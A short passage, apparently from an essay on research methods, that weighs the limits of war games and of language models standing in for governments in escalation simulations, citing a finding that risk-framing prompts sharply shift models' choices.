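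This behaviour matches the preventive attack in the earlier model, but players risk no lives when they order an attack, and may order one partly to make the game interesting. The designers also decide how powerful the technology becomes and which actions are available. Officials can learn of an escalation path they had not considered, but they cannot infer from the game how likely a real government is to follow it. Nor do the results show whether a team attacked because it distrusted the leader's aims or only because it feared the leader's capabilities.

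Language models are the weakest substitutes for governments. Pham and colleagues found that telling a model to be more or less willing to take risks changed its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas people's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. A researcher who asks a model to act as a cautious or ambitious Chinese government may therefore learn mostly how the model interprets those adjectives.
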